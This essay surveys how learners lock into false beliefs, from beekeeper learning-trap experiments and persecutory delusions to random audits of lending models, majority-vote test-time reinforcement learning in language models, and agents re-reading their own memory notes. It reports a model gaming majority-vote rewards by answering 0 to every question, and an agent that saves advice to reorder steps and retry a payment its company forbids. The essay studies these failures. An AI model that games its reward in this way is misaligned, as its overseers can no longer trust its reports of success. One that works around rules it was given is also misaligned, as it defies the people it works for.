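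A high score shows that an agent's actions can distort its beliefs, but the distortion may disappear as soon as the agent sees the result. To test for lock-in, the auditor can force the first few choices in a game like the one with five slot machines, then let the agent play freely. If the agent keeps returning to the machine it was forced to choose, even though it loses more often there than it would on the others, its actions are influencing its beliefs more than the evidence is.

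## Avoiding the evidence that would correct a false belief

The simulated agent that distrusted its advisers still saw the result of every guess. Outside a card game, people often learn about an option only if they choose it. Someone who has one bad meal at a restaurant and never returns won't find out that the usual cook was away that day. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call this a learning trap, a false belief that remains stable even with extensive experience.

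### Why pessimism outlasts optimism

Suppose an option gains 1 point with probability 0.7 and loses 1 point otherwise, so it is worth 0.4 points per try on average. A learner starts at zero and abandons the option for good once its total falls below zero. Let x be the probability that the total ever falls one point below its starting value. The first try does this immediately with probability 0.3. Otherwise the learner is one point up and has to fall by a point twice, which has probability x². This gives:

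x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

The solutions are 1 and 0.3/0.7. The smaller one is correct because the total tends to rise, so some learners never fall below zero. About 43 percent of learners therefore end up with a stable false belief that the option loses points. Seven in ten of these learners quit after a single try. Their arithmetic is correct, since the option did lose points on average while they were using it.

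Now suppose the option gains a point with probability 0.3 and loses one otherwise. A learner who wins on the first try may wrongly think the option is good, but will then keep trying it and collect the evidence that corrects the mistake. After that first win, the total takes five more tries on average to fall below zero.

Patience makes the trap less likely. If learners abandon the good option only when they are 5 points down, just 1.4 percent of them ever do so. But they also lose 5 points instead of 1 on every bad option before giving it up.

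### Beekeepers who stop looking

Learning traps can form without bad luck. In the 2018 experiments by Rich and Gureckis, participants played beekeepers who chose whether to harvest honey from a hive after seeing one of its bees. The bees varied in four features, and a particular combination of two made them dangerous (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021, *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?*). Harvesting always earned 1 point from a friendly hive and lost 3 from a dangerous one.

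Suppose that only bees with both spots and antennae are dangerous. After a few stings, a player may decide to avoid all spotted bees, including the harmless ones without antennae. The player is never stung again and finds honey in every hive they open. In a round of 16 different bees, they earn 8 points instead of the 12 they would earn with the full rule, but they see nothing that would show them they are missing points.

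*How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) reports that when participants saw only what was in the hives they chose, about 20 percent learned the full rule and about 45 percent settled on a single feature. Most participants who also saw what was in the hives they avoided learned the full rule. FORRT's replication database lists two successful replications of this effect on its page for *The limits of learning*. In one, the difference between the feedback groups in following a one-feature rule was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original study.

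*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports more detailed results from an earlier version with 101 participants. Each participant made 64 choices with feedback, then took a test without feedback.

| | Feedback only on opened hives | Feedback on every hive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices in the test, % | 71.5 | 81.5 |
| Choices that fit a one-feature rule, % | 83 | 74 |
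| Estimated share of dangerous hives, % (true share 25) | 35.8 | 28.2 |
| Players who named the two relevant features, % | 22.9 | 40.4 |

The differences in the last two rows narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second row, a player who followed the full rule perfectly would score 75, because the two rules agree on 12 of the 16 bees. The players with limited feedback opened more hives than the others in the first quarter of the game, so they did not lack curiosity.

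Rich and Gureckis also ran the task on a simulated learner that gradually pays more attention to whichever features seem useful. It fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the bees it approached. When it received feedback on the same number of bees, chosen at random, it no longer fell into the trap, so the problem was how the bees were selected rather than a lack of feedback.

In one experiment by Budiono and colleagues, 19 trapped players practiced alone for another 64 trials, and none learned the full rule. Another 25 could watch the choices, but not the results, of a computer-controlled partner that followed the full rule, and about a third of them escaped the trap. Hardly anyone escaped after watching a partner that relied on the other relevant feature, even though this partner also opened the harmless hives they were avoiding. Players may have thought this partner was incompetent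 because it avoided hives they knew were safe.

Li and colleagues reversed the payoffs, so that most hives lost players 1 point and a few earned them 3. The odds that a player used the full rule rather than a one-feature rule rose about eightfold. The researchers suggest that frequent losses made players more attentive. But the reversal also changed which mistakes players could see. Relying on one feature now made players too optimistic, so they opened too many hives and got stung, which gave them evidence that their belief was false.

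### Precautions that protect a persecutory belief

Persecutory delusions give people a strong reason to avoid evidence. The person in the earlier example stays indoors because they fear hostile neighbours. Staying indoors is a safety behaviour, something people do to prevent a harm they fear.

Other safety behaviours let the person collect evidence but make it nearly useless for correcting the belief. Someone might go out but avoid eye contact, keep their distance and plan an escape. *Automated psychological therapy using virtual reality (VR) for patients with persecutory delusions* explains that such patients attribute their safety to these precautions instead of concluding that there was no threat.

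Suppose a person thinks that hostile strangers would attack on half of all unguarded outings. Each safe unguarded outing halves the odds that strangers are hostile. If the person also thinks that precautions prevent 95 percent of attacks, a safe guarded outing multiplies those odds by only 0.975, and it takes about 27 such outings to halve them. The person could update perfectly and still hold the belief for years. A person who avoids eye contact also misses most of the friendly faces that would be evidence against the belief.

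If safety behaviours sustain delusions, patients who drop them should improve more than patients who face the same situations while still using them. *Virtual reality in the treatment of persecutory delusions* reports a test of this in which 30 patients spent half an hour in a virtual lift or underground train with other passengers. The researchers encouraged half of the patients to drop their safety behaviours and the other half to use them. Conviction in the delusion fell by 22 percent more in the group encouraged to drop them (p = 0.024). However, *Efficacy of immersive extended reality (XR) interventions on different symptom domains* notes that the trial was small and not blinded.

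*Working Mechanisms of Virtual Reality Based CBT for Paranoia* (Geraets, Van Beilen and colleagues, 2018) analysed a larger trial in which 58 patients received up to sixteen sessions of virtual reality therapy and 58 received their usual treatment. The therapy reduced paranoid thinking, and a reduction in safety behaviours statistically accounted for the effect. But the comparison group had no extra therapy, so other benefits of regular sessions could have contributed.

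*Automated virtual reality cognitive therapy versus virtual reality mental relaxation therapy* (Freeman, Lister and colleagues, 2023) used a more demanding comparison. The trial randomly assigned 80 patients with persistent persecutory delusions either to practise dropping their safety behaviours in a virtual shopping centre or to do relaxation exercises on a virtual beach or in similar places. Delusions improved substantially in both groups, with no significant difference in conviction (−2.2 points out of 100, 95% CI −12.8 to 8.4). The trial therefore failed to support this therapy over relaxation. However, the shopping-centre group did not reduce their safety behaviours more than the relaxation group, so the trial could not test what happens when one group does.

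Jeppesen, Vernal and colleagues (2026), in *Potential Mechanisms of Change in Virtual Reality-based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy*, analysed 186 patients in a Danish trial who had completed either virtual reality therapy or standard cognitive behavioural therapy. The virtual reality group averaged 98 minutes of exposure to feared situations during their sessions and the standard group averaged 9, yet paranoia fell by similar amounts in both. The standard group may have tested their fears between sessions, however. Patients whose active precautions decreased tended to become less paranoid, whichever therapy they had, but Jeppesen and colleagues took no measurements during treatment, so they can't tell which change came first.

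Safety behaviours are still a plausible reason why persecutory delusions last, but the larger trials provide little evidence that getting patients to drop these behaviours works better than other therapy.

### Deciding after two beads

People with delusions also tend to gather less evidence before deciding, which psychologists call jumping to conclusions. The usual test is the beads task, which uses two jars. One contains, for example, 85 black beads and 15 red ones, and the other contains the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one jar, and the participant says when they are certain which jar it is. Around 40 to 70 percent of people with delusions decide after one or two beads, compared with 10 to 20 percent of others, according to Taylor, Hutton and Dudley (2014) in *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis*.

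Deciding early can be reasonable. Two black beads in a row should make someone 97 percent confident that they came from the mostly black jar. With proportions of 60 to 40, though, two beads of the same colour justify only 69 percent confidence.

Ermakova, Gileadi and colleagues (2019), in *Cost Evaluation During Decision-Making in Patients at Early Stages of Psychosis*, used this harder version, with fish from two lakes in place of beads. They tested 31 people with early psychosis or at high risk of it, nearly all unmedicated, and 31 healthy controls. When participants could see up to 20 fish without losing points, the best strategy was to look at all of them, but the patients looked at 8.1 on average and the controls at 12.0. When participants lost more points for each extra fish than for the last, the difference nearly disappeared, and both groups looked at more fish than the ideal of one.

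Judging by Ermakova and colleagues' statistical model, the patients acted as though looking at a free fish had a cost. This imagined cost was higher in patients with more severe psychotic symptoms (a correlation of 0.6). An earlier analysis of people with chronic schizophrenia instead attributed early decisions to random choices, so the reason patients decide early may change as the illness progresses.

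Sampling too little is a different problem from sampling selectively. In the beads task, beads arrive in random order, so a player who decides too early is equally likely to be wrong about either jar, and drawing more beads would help. A beekeeper trapped in a false belief can open thousands of hives and stay wrong, because the belief determines which hives they open.

If each learner had only one try at the option that wins 70 percent of the time, their individual estimates would be poor, but the average would be exactly right (0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4). The learners in the earlier example became too pessimistic as a group because they stopped after losses and continued after gains. The beads task can't detect this problem because participants choose how many beads to see but not which ones.

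### Looking at the evidence without using it

Avoiding evidence may not explain why people prone to psychosis keep false beliefs. Zhao, Deng and Cannon (2024) tested this in *Impaired belief revision yet intact information seeking in positive schizotypy* with 175 members of the public, not patients, whom they recruited online. Positive schizotypy means having unusual beliefs and experiences that resemble mild psychotic symptoms.

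Participants saw 24 social scenes, each in a heavily blurred picture, then a slightly blurred one, then a clear one. At each stage they rated four explanations: one true, one absurd and two "lures" that seemed plausible only while the picture was blurred. They could skip the clearer pictures, but for each one they skipped, they had to do a filler task and wait three seconds.

Participants with higher positive schizotypy did not skip more pictures (p = 0.65), but they revised their beliefs less. Most people came to prefer the true explanation as the picture cleared, while those with high scores kept rating the lures about as plausible as the true explanation. Higher scores were strongly associated with less revision even in scenes where participants had looked at all three pictures (standardised effect −0.60).

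A learning trap cannot produce this result, because these participants had the evidence in front of them. Skipping pictures was common, since only 92 of the 175 participants saw all three pictures in even one scene. A strong link between skipping and schizotypy should therefore have been visible, despite Zhao and colleagues' worry that the task was too easy to tempt people to skip.

The participants may not have been clinging to a false belief. Those with high questionnaire scores raised their ratings of the true explanation but did not lower their ratings of the others, and they also rated absurd explanations highly. They may accept too many possibilities at once, whereas someone with a delusion is usually committed to one. Careless answers could produce a similar pattern if people who clicked through the ratings without thinking also agreed with odd statements on the questionnaire. Zhao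 and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding people who finished too quickly or gave every explanation the same rating.

The pictures showed strangers in ordinary social situations and were safe to look at. Someone might be willing to look at a clearer photograph but still refuse to walk past a neighbour they fear. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which patients with a first psychotic episode skipped more trials of mentally demanding tasks than healthy people did, though this may reflect low motivation rather than avoidance of contrary evidence. Avoidance could still protect a particular frightening belief, but the picture study is good evidence that people with mild psychosis-like traits are not generally reluctant to look at new evidence.

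People in general can also fail to learn from complete feedback. Bordalo (2025), in *Discussion of “Limits of Learning”*, cites an experiment in which participants repeatedly used a medical test result to predict whether someone had a disease. They saw the correct answer every time, yet continued to neglect how rare the disease was for up to 200 rounds. Participants who received no statistics about the disease or the test formed more accurate beliefs, perhaps because they paid more attention to the results.

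### Machines that see only what they chose

Rich and Gureckis (2019), in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity*, warn that machines can develop biases for many of the same reasons as people, including learning from the results of their own decisions. One example is the predictive policing software described earlier, which sends officers back to places where they have already found crime. Similarly, a music recommendation system that wrongly predicts nobody will like a song will rarely play it, so it collects little evidence that listeners enjoy it.

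Some newer agents can also choose what to practise, including self-evolving systems in Jiang's 2026 survey that write their own training questions. Such an agent might sensibly save computing time by dropping the kinds of task it nearly always fails. If a broken tool makes it fail every spreadsheet task in its first week, it may stop practising them and go on treating them as impossible after someone repairs the tool. Meanwhile, its success rate on the tasks it does practise could rise steadily. This example is hypothetical, but the lending model of Valdrighi and colleagues got stuck in much the same way.

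More data of the same kind would not help that agent, or a bank that sees repayments only from the applicants it approves. Suppose a bank approves 60 percent of applicants and 95 percent of them repay, so that approved applicants who repay make up 57 percent of all applicants. The other 40 percent might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the share of all applicants who would repay could be anywhere from 57 to 97 percent. A million more loans to the same kind of borrower would make the bank's estimate of the 95 percent repayment rate more precise but leave that range just as wide. If the bank guessed that refused applicants resemble approved ones, it would contradict the predictions it used to refuse them.

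### The random-audit test

To find out whether a learner is trapped in a false belief, an auditor can reserve a small stream of randomly chosen cases and record each case's probability of selection. The learner should not train on these cases until the auditor has compared the learner's predictions with the outcomes.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the bank. Its model approves 600 and refuses the other 400, because it predicts only 40 percent of them would repay. The auditor approves each refused applicant with probability 0.05, which in this case adds 20 loans. Of the 600 borrowers the model approved, 570 repay, and of the 20 the auditor approved, 16 repay.

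The bank's records now show that 586 of 620 borrowers repaid, or 94.5 percent. This overstates the rate for all applicants, because the records contain so few of the people the model refused. To correct it, the auditor divides each repayment by the probability that the bank would make that loan:

estimated repayments = 570 / 1 + 16 / 0.05 = 570 + 320 = 890

About 89 percent of all applicants would therefore repay, whereas the model's predictions imply 73 percent. The audit also estimates that 80 percent of refused applicants would repay. With only 20 loans, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 58 to 92 percent, but it excludes the model's prediction of 40 percent.

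Deciding whether the bank should change its policy takes more data. If a repaid loan earns £100 and a default costs £300, lending is profitable when more than 75 percent of borrowers repay. Estimating the repayment rate to within 5 percentage points would take about 250 audit loans, which would require about 12,500 applicants at the current audit probability. Raising that probability to 0.2 would reduce the number of applicants needed to about 3,100, but the bank would take the same total risk in a quarter of the time.

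The model would also overestimate the cost of checking its predictions. If only 40 percent of the 20 extra borrowers repaid, as the model predicts, the bank would lose £2,800, but in the example it earns £400. Similarly, someone who believes that strangers are waiting to attack greatly overestimates the danger of going out unguarded. The learner's forecast of the risk is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to run the audit.

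Low audit probabilities make the estimate unstable. At a probability of 0.05, each extra loan represents 20 applicants, so one more default would lower the estimate for all applicants by 2 percentage points. At zero, the auditor has no extra loans to reweight. A small audit may also miss a rare type of case, just as a random sample of an agent's possible tasks might miss spreadsheets. The auditor can give neglected types a higher probability and correct for this in the same calculation.

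An audit is riskier when the learner has to act in order to observe. A company can check its malware detector by sending random files to human analysts, which takes only the analysts' time. A bank has to risk money to run such an audit, and a hospital shouldn't give patients random drug doses just to test a model's beliefs. Where a random action could do serious harm, the auditor can use a simulation or limit the audit to choices that experts consider acceptable, but neither method shows what happens in the cases it leaves out.

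After scoring the predictions, the auditor can train a copy of the learner, with the same weights, on the audit cases and test it on new random cases. If its predictions improve, missing evidence was probably keeping the false belief in place. If they hardly change despite plenty of clear examples, the learner has a problem more like that of Zhao and colleagues' participants, and better data will not be enough to fix it.

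## Language models trained on their own majority answer

A language model that marks its own practice questions gets no outside answers, unlike the bank in the audit example, which at least learns whether the borrowers it approves repay. In reinforcement learning, a model becomes more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward, and for maths or science questions the reward usually depends on an answer key. Keys are expensive to write, and for the hardest questions nobody may have one. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025) replaced the key with the model's own most frequent answer. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions without seeing the answers.

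### Training by majority vote

The training repeats five steps:

1. The model answers an unlabelled question many times, with some randomness so that its answers can differ. Zuo and colleagues used 64 samples.
2. A program takes the most frequent final answer as correct.
3. Each sample earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't.
4. An update makes samples with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all the samples agree, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question.
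5. The updated model moves on to other questions, and later returns to the same ones.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the wrong one 60 percent of the time. In a vote of nine samples, the wrong answer wins about 73 percent of the time. An update with a step size of 0.1 raises its share from 60 to about 61 percent if it wins by six to three, and lowers it to about 59 percent if it loses by the same margin. Because it wins more often than it loses, its share tends to rise, which makes it more likely to win the next vote.

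A larger vote doesn't help. With 65 samples, the wrong answer wins about 95 percent of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong from errors that occur because a different answer happens to win in a small sample. Extra samples make the second kind of error less common but don't correct the first.

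Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push on an answer's log-odds when there are two answers and three samples:

average push = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

Here p is the answer's current share. The push is zero at 50 percent, strongest at about 79 percent, and close to zero again near 100 percent. A slight preference therefore tends to grow into near-certainty, after which the model stops learning from the question. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that other rewards based on a model's own outputs, such as its confidence, also sharpen the model's initial preferences. Hybrid predictive coding could reinforce a mistaken fast guess in much the same way.

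### Agreement outruns accuracy

The method often works well. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model, from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1 to 54.9 percent, although its score on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, fell slightly from 29.1 to 27.7 percent. After training, some models' single answers were more accurate than their majority votes had been before training, which is surprising because those votes were the only source of labels at the start.

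Zuo and colleagues also report that training by vote worked almost as well as training on the true answers. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, found a much larger gap with Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024. Training by vote raised its accuracy from 7.5 to 22.1 percent, whereas training on the true answers raised it to 62.7 percent. Agreement, the share of samples that give the most frequent answer, rose much faster with votes than with true answers. Accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its ceiling.

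Average accuracy can rise even as a model gets worse on many questions. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 120 questions and wrong on 80, and makes up 60 percent of the samples on each. On the 80 questions, the right answer makes up 30 percent. Training then raises the most common answer to 95 percent on every question and cuts the right answer on the 80 questions to 3 percent. Overall accuracy rises from 48 to 58 percent, but the model now almost never gives the right answer on those 80 questions.

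*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in individual problems. It calls a problem "degraded" if the model could solve it at first and then became less accurate on it, and "learned" if the model could not solve it at first but later could. Across three models and two tests, 21.6 percent of problems degraded and 0.7 percent were learned. The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

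| Model | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % | Degraded, % | Learned, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.9 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.2 | 81.0 | 13.8 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9 | 89.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that the gains are "largely an illusion of learning", which seems too harsh. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose by 36 points with only 0.4 percent of problems counted as learned, so the category leaves out a lot of useful improvement, such as solving a problem every time instead of half the time. But the results for Llama show that an average can hide a lot of damage.

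### Zero as the answer to everything

A model's samples can all agree and still be wrong. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by majority vote. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving the final answer 0 to unrelated questions. For a question about making a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. For a question about the top speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned full reward because all the samples agreed. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had pointed out that a model could exploit majority voting in this way.

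This is a poor analogue of a delusion, because the model could still work out the right answers. It had learned a habit of what to write in the final line, and an auditor who read only that line could easily mistake the habit for a false belief.

The collapse depends on how many questions the model trains on. He and colleagues found that training was stable with up to 128 questions, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. Ding explains this with a simplified model in which some parameters affect one question and others affect all of them, for example by making 0 more likely everywhere. With more questions, the model trains on each one less often, so each takes longer to settle. The shared parameters learn from every question, so their influence grows just as fast as before and has more time to take over. If the questions initially favour different answers in equal numbers, collapse begins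 at roughly:

number of questions = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(0.096 / initial push))

Here λ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer, δ is the small random imbalance that starts the collapse, and the initial push comes from Ding's earlier formula. A model that starts with 55 percent confidence in its most likely answers would collapse with about half as many questions as one that starts with 60 percent. If the starting confidence is above about 79 percent, small shared biases die out instead of growing.

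Ding tested the explanation by training a small transformer without labels. Removing the shared influence prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence about the cause in that network, but a large language model has many shared influences that nobody could remove as cleanly.

### Close races end early

A small training set can protect a model from collapsing onto one answer, but individual questions can still settle on wrong ones. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that the second most likely answer ends up winning:

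P(runner-up wins) = P(Z > (gap + shift) / (noise × √step size))

Z is a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The gap is the leading answer's initial advantage in log-odds, and the noise comes from chance in the early votes. The shift is zero if each answer has its own parameter.

With two answers and nine samples, the noise is about 0.46. If the leader starts with 52 percent and the step size is 0.1, the runner-up has about a 29 percent chance of eventually winning. A step size of 0.01 cuts this to about 4 percent, because the model takes more votes before its preferences change much. If the leader starts with 60 percent, the runner-up's chance is well below 1 percent even with the larger step size. It has a 27 percent chance of winning the first vote, but winning one vote rarely changes the preferences enough for it to win overall.

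In a real network, the answers share parameters, so lowering the probability of one also affects the others. Suppose a question has options A to J, with A slightly ahead of B, and training lowers the probabilities of the other eight. If the network's parameters tie A to those eight more closely than they tie B, A's probability falls with them and B may become the most likely answer. The shift in the formula accounts for this effect.

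Hwang and colleagues tested their theory on three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. In most runs, they trained a model on a single question until one letter reached 95 percent, which they counted as lock-in. Before training, they measured how updates to each letter would affect the others, then simulated the votes to predict which letter would win.

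The simulations had no fitted constants, yet they predicted the actual outcomes better than a logistic model fitted to those outcomes. The logistic model used the gap between the two leading answers, the highest probability and the overall uncertainty at the start. The simulations' Brier scores were between 0.117 and 0.159, which was 0.057 to 0.084 lower than the logistic model's. (A Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better.) The formula did almost as well as the simulations when a third answer was unlikely to catch up. A version without the shift failed badly because it could never favour the runner-up.

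These scores exclude runs in which the predicted winner was nearly certain, so they measure success on the harder cases. The predictions ranked those cases well, but the probabilities were too extreme for some models and not extreme enough for others.

Hwang and colleagues also trained models on sets of 2 to 64 questions at once. In the sets of 64, the initial leader won on 68 percent of questions, close to the predicted 67 percent. It would have won on 83 percent if the model had trained on each question separately. In the sets they kept training for 300 steps, no rival later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in.

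That is strong evidence of lock-in under those conditions, but Rahman and colleagues saw their model collapse after 500 steps on a much larger set. A shared bias might eventually overturn answers that looked settled. The experiments also used single-letter answers that the model gave without written reasoning. Nobody has shown that the formula works for questions that require a long solution, where small early changes can lead to many different answers.

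### How wrong votes can cancel out

Zuo and colleagues' models came to beat their own original votes, which would be hard to explain if voting only strengthened each favourite answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that models learn from one question how to answer others. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 256 different questions at each step, adding up the changes from all 256 votes to make a single update. In batches of 64 or more, a question's own vote accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in its answers.

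In the first batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions for which the model could still produce a mix of right and wrong samples. The combined update made the right answer more likely on 82 percent of them, because what the model learned from the other questions usually outweighed the wrong vote.

This works if the wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions. The useful changes partly agree across questions, so they add up faster than the errors do. If each wrong vote pushes as hard as a right one, the size of the errors relative to the useful update is:

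relative error = √(w / (1 + (B − 1) × ρ))

Here w is the share of wrong votes, B is the number of questions in the batch, and ρ is how closely the useful changes from different questions align. Wilson and colleagues measured ρ at about 0.022 on questions with a correct majority. If 30 percent of votes are wrong, the relative error is 50 percent for a batch of 10 questions, 21 percent for 256 and 7 percent for 2,560.

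Larger batches can't remove errors that share a direction. To show this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted true labels in two ways and measured how closely the average update matched the correct direction, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (the opposite direction). Random errors in 20 percent of labels left the score at about 1. The same number of errors chosen by a shared rule, which rewarded short wrong answers and penalised long right ones, lowered it to 0.29. Updates based on real majority votes scored 0.997.

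The model also improved on problems it had not trained on. Its majority answer was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as random variation between votes would produce. But on all of MATH-500, training with voting raised the accuracy of the majority answer only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, while training with true labels raised it to 84.5 percent. Training with voting can end in a different place from training with true labels even if each update points in nearly the right direction.

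Cancellation and lock-in occur under different training conditions. Hwang and colleagues mostly trained on one question at a time, so that question's votes determined the outcome. Wilson and colleagues trained briefly on a large, varied set of questions. Test-time training often falls between these cases. For example, Zuo and colleagues went through AIME 2024 as many as 80 times. Each time a question is repeated, the same wrong vote can influence the model again. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when questions repeat. They also expect it to fail on widely shared misconceptions, because many questions would then produce the same error.

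The model's earlier training matters too. Among the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only those specialised in maths improved reliably with voting. Llama-3.2-3B also improved if they first trained it on written-out reasoning, but not if they trained it only on final solutions. A model that already reasons well produces better answers to vote on, and it may gain more from answering consistently.

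### Detecting a wrong majority

The most direct check is to compare agreement with accuracy on a small set of questions with known answers. Accuracy can't exceed agreement on the same samples, since the right answer can't be more common than the most common one. The gap is zero only if the right answer is the most common, or tied for most common, on every question. In the earlier example, the gap grew from 12 to 37 points. Rising agreement alone is not a warning sign, because agreement also rises when a model learns the right answers.

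The auditor should include some of the labelled questions in training, with the answers hidden from the training program, and keep the rest out. The auditor can then use the included questions to check whether the model is reinforcing its own mistakes, and the others to check whether it is improving in general. Average accuracy could rise on both sets even if the model gets worse on some questions, so the auditor should also track the probability of a right answer for each question. The labelled set can still miss a problem limited to an unusual type of question, and it may reveal damage only after it has happened.

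Lin and colleagues look for earlier signs without using labels. They track the flip rate, which is how often a question's majority answer changes from one step to the next. When Llama's flip rate on MATH-500 was high, an average of 41.1 percent of its samples had the right answer. After the flip rate collapsed, this fell to 3.3 percent. They used the flip rate to weaken updates on contested questions, give small rewards to popular minority answers, and skip some updates once a contested question had settled. For Llama, this reduced the share of problems that degraded from 60.2 to 28.0 percent.

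The flip rate, which is how often consecutive majority votes disagree, falls when a model settles on any answer, right or wrong. With two possible answers and nine samples per vote, it is 39 percent when each sample has a 60 percent chance of giving the favoured answer, and 0.2 percent when that chance is 90 percent. If the model strongly favours a wrong answer from the start, there may be no flips. Lin and colleagues found the flip rate most useful where initial accuracy was between 30 and 70 percent.

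Before training begins, when it is still easy to intervene, Hwang and colleagues' method can identify questions on which the leading answers are nearly tied. It requires access to the model's parameters and a fixed list of answers, and it predicts which answer will win but does not show whether that answer is true. Predicting collapse across a whole training set is harder. Ding's predictions ranked runs by risk, but they underestimated how often runs collapsed and were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

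An auditor with only a few correct labels could use some of them on questions where the top two answers get nearly the same number of votes, since a correct label is most likely to change the outcome there. The rest should go to randomly chosen questions, because when a model starts out certain of a wrong answer, the vote won't be close and the majority answer won't change often.

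## Agents that read back their own notes

An agent's beliefs can drift even if its model's weights never change. Many agents store written records, such as past answers or lessons from earlier tasks. When a new task arrives, a program searches these records and shows the model a few relevant ones. The agent uses them to answer, then saves its answer as another record. If the answer is wrong, it can reappear in a later task as apparent evidence.

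### An excuse saved as advice

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-confirmation trap, in which an agent makes an error and then endorses it in a stored lesson. In the paper's example, a travel company forbids customers to pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to do it anyway, and the system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order, and saves advice to reorder them and try again. If it had saved an accurate record of the failure, that would not be an instance of the trap. The rejected payment was evidence against the plan, but the agent explained it away, much as the learner in Erdmann and Mathys's simulation explained away observations that didn't fit.

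Zhu and colleagues had people check the lessons that agents saved from simulated retail tasks. When an agent reflected on a single attempt of its own, 22 percent of its lessons fell into the trap. The share was 11 percent when the same model compared four attempts. In the researchers' method, two different models make two attempts each, a third model proposes lessons, and a lesson is saved only if both of the first two models approve it. Five percent of the lessons saved this way fell into the trap. Requiring both approvals rejected 88 percent of incorrect proposals, compared with 60 to 68 percent for either reviewer alone, but it also rejected 18 percent of the correct ones.

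Bad lessons are easy to overlook because a flawed memory can still be useful overall. Across three kinds of customer service task, the agent that reflected on its attempts one at a time succeeded 77.7 percent of the time, slightly more than an agent with no memory (76.4 percent).

Agents often follow a wrong note even when the current task contradicts it. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave web-browsing agents plausible but incorrect advice, and five models followed it at the first step on 63 to 72 percent of tasks. When Qwen3.5-27B followed the advice, it succeeded on 23.5 percent of tasks, compared with 49.0 percent of the same tasks without the advice. The weakest model's success rate fell by only about 2 percentage points, because it failed most of these tasks even without the advice. The researchers wrote the advice and chose tasks on which memory had already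 changed a Qwen model's results, so the damage on ordinary tasks is probably smaller.

### One question asked 150 times

These experiments show how a bad note gets in and what effect it has next, but not what happens over many rounds of writing and reading. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, the source of the 99 percent false store mentioned earlier, tests this. The researchers invented companies and gave each one a figure, such as revenue of 68.91 million, then changed one digit to make a false version. In the main experiment, each store began with nine false records and one true one. At each of 150 steps, a program drew eight records at random, the agent answered a plain question about the company, and its answer became a new record. No records were removed, so the original true record remained and the false share could not rise above 159 out of 160, or 99.4 percent.

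The agent affects this loop only through its copy function, which is the probability of a false answer for each possible number of false records among the eight. The table shows the average copy functions of two models, in percent.

| False records among the eight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 93 | 100 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1 | 13 | 23 | 27 | 40 | 59 | 86 | 100 |

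Gemma usually gives the true answer if it sees two true records, but rarely if it sees only one. At the first step there is only one to see, and the draw includes it 80 percent of the time. The chance that Gemma writes a falsehood is therefore:

0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.944

If Gemma's first record is false, the chance that its next one is also false is 95 percent. After ten false records in a row, that chance is 97 percent, because the one true record turns up less and less often. But if Gemma writes a true record first, the chance that its next record is false drops to 51 percent. After a second true record, it drops to 28 percent, even though three quarters of the store is still false.

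Two of Gemma's actual runs diverged in this way after first draws that each contained seven false records. In one run, Gemma answered correctly, went on to write the truth 148 times out of 150, and ended with a store that was 7 percent false. In the other, it wrote a falsehood, never wrote the truth, and ended with a store that was 99.4 percent false.

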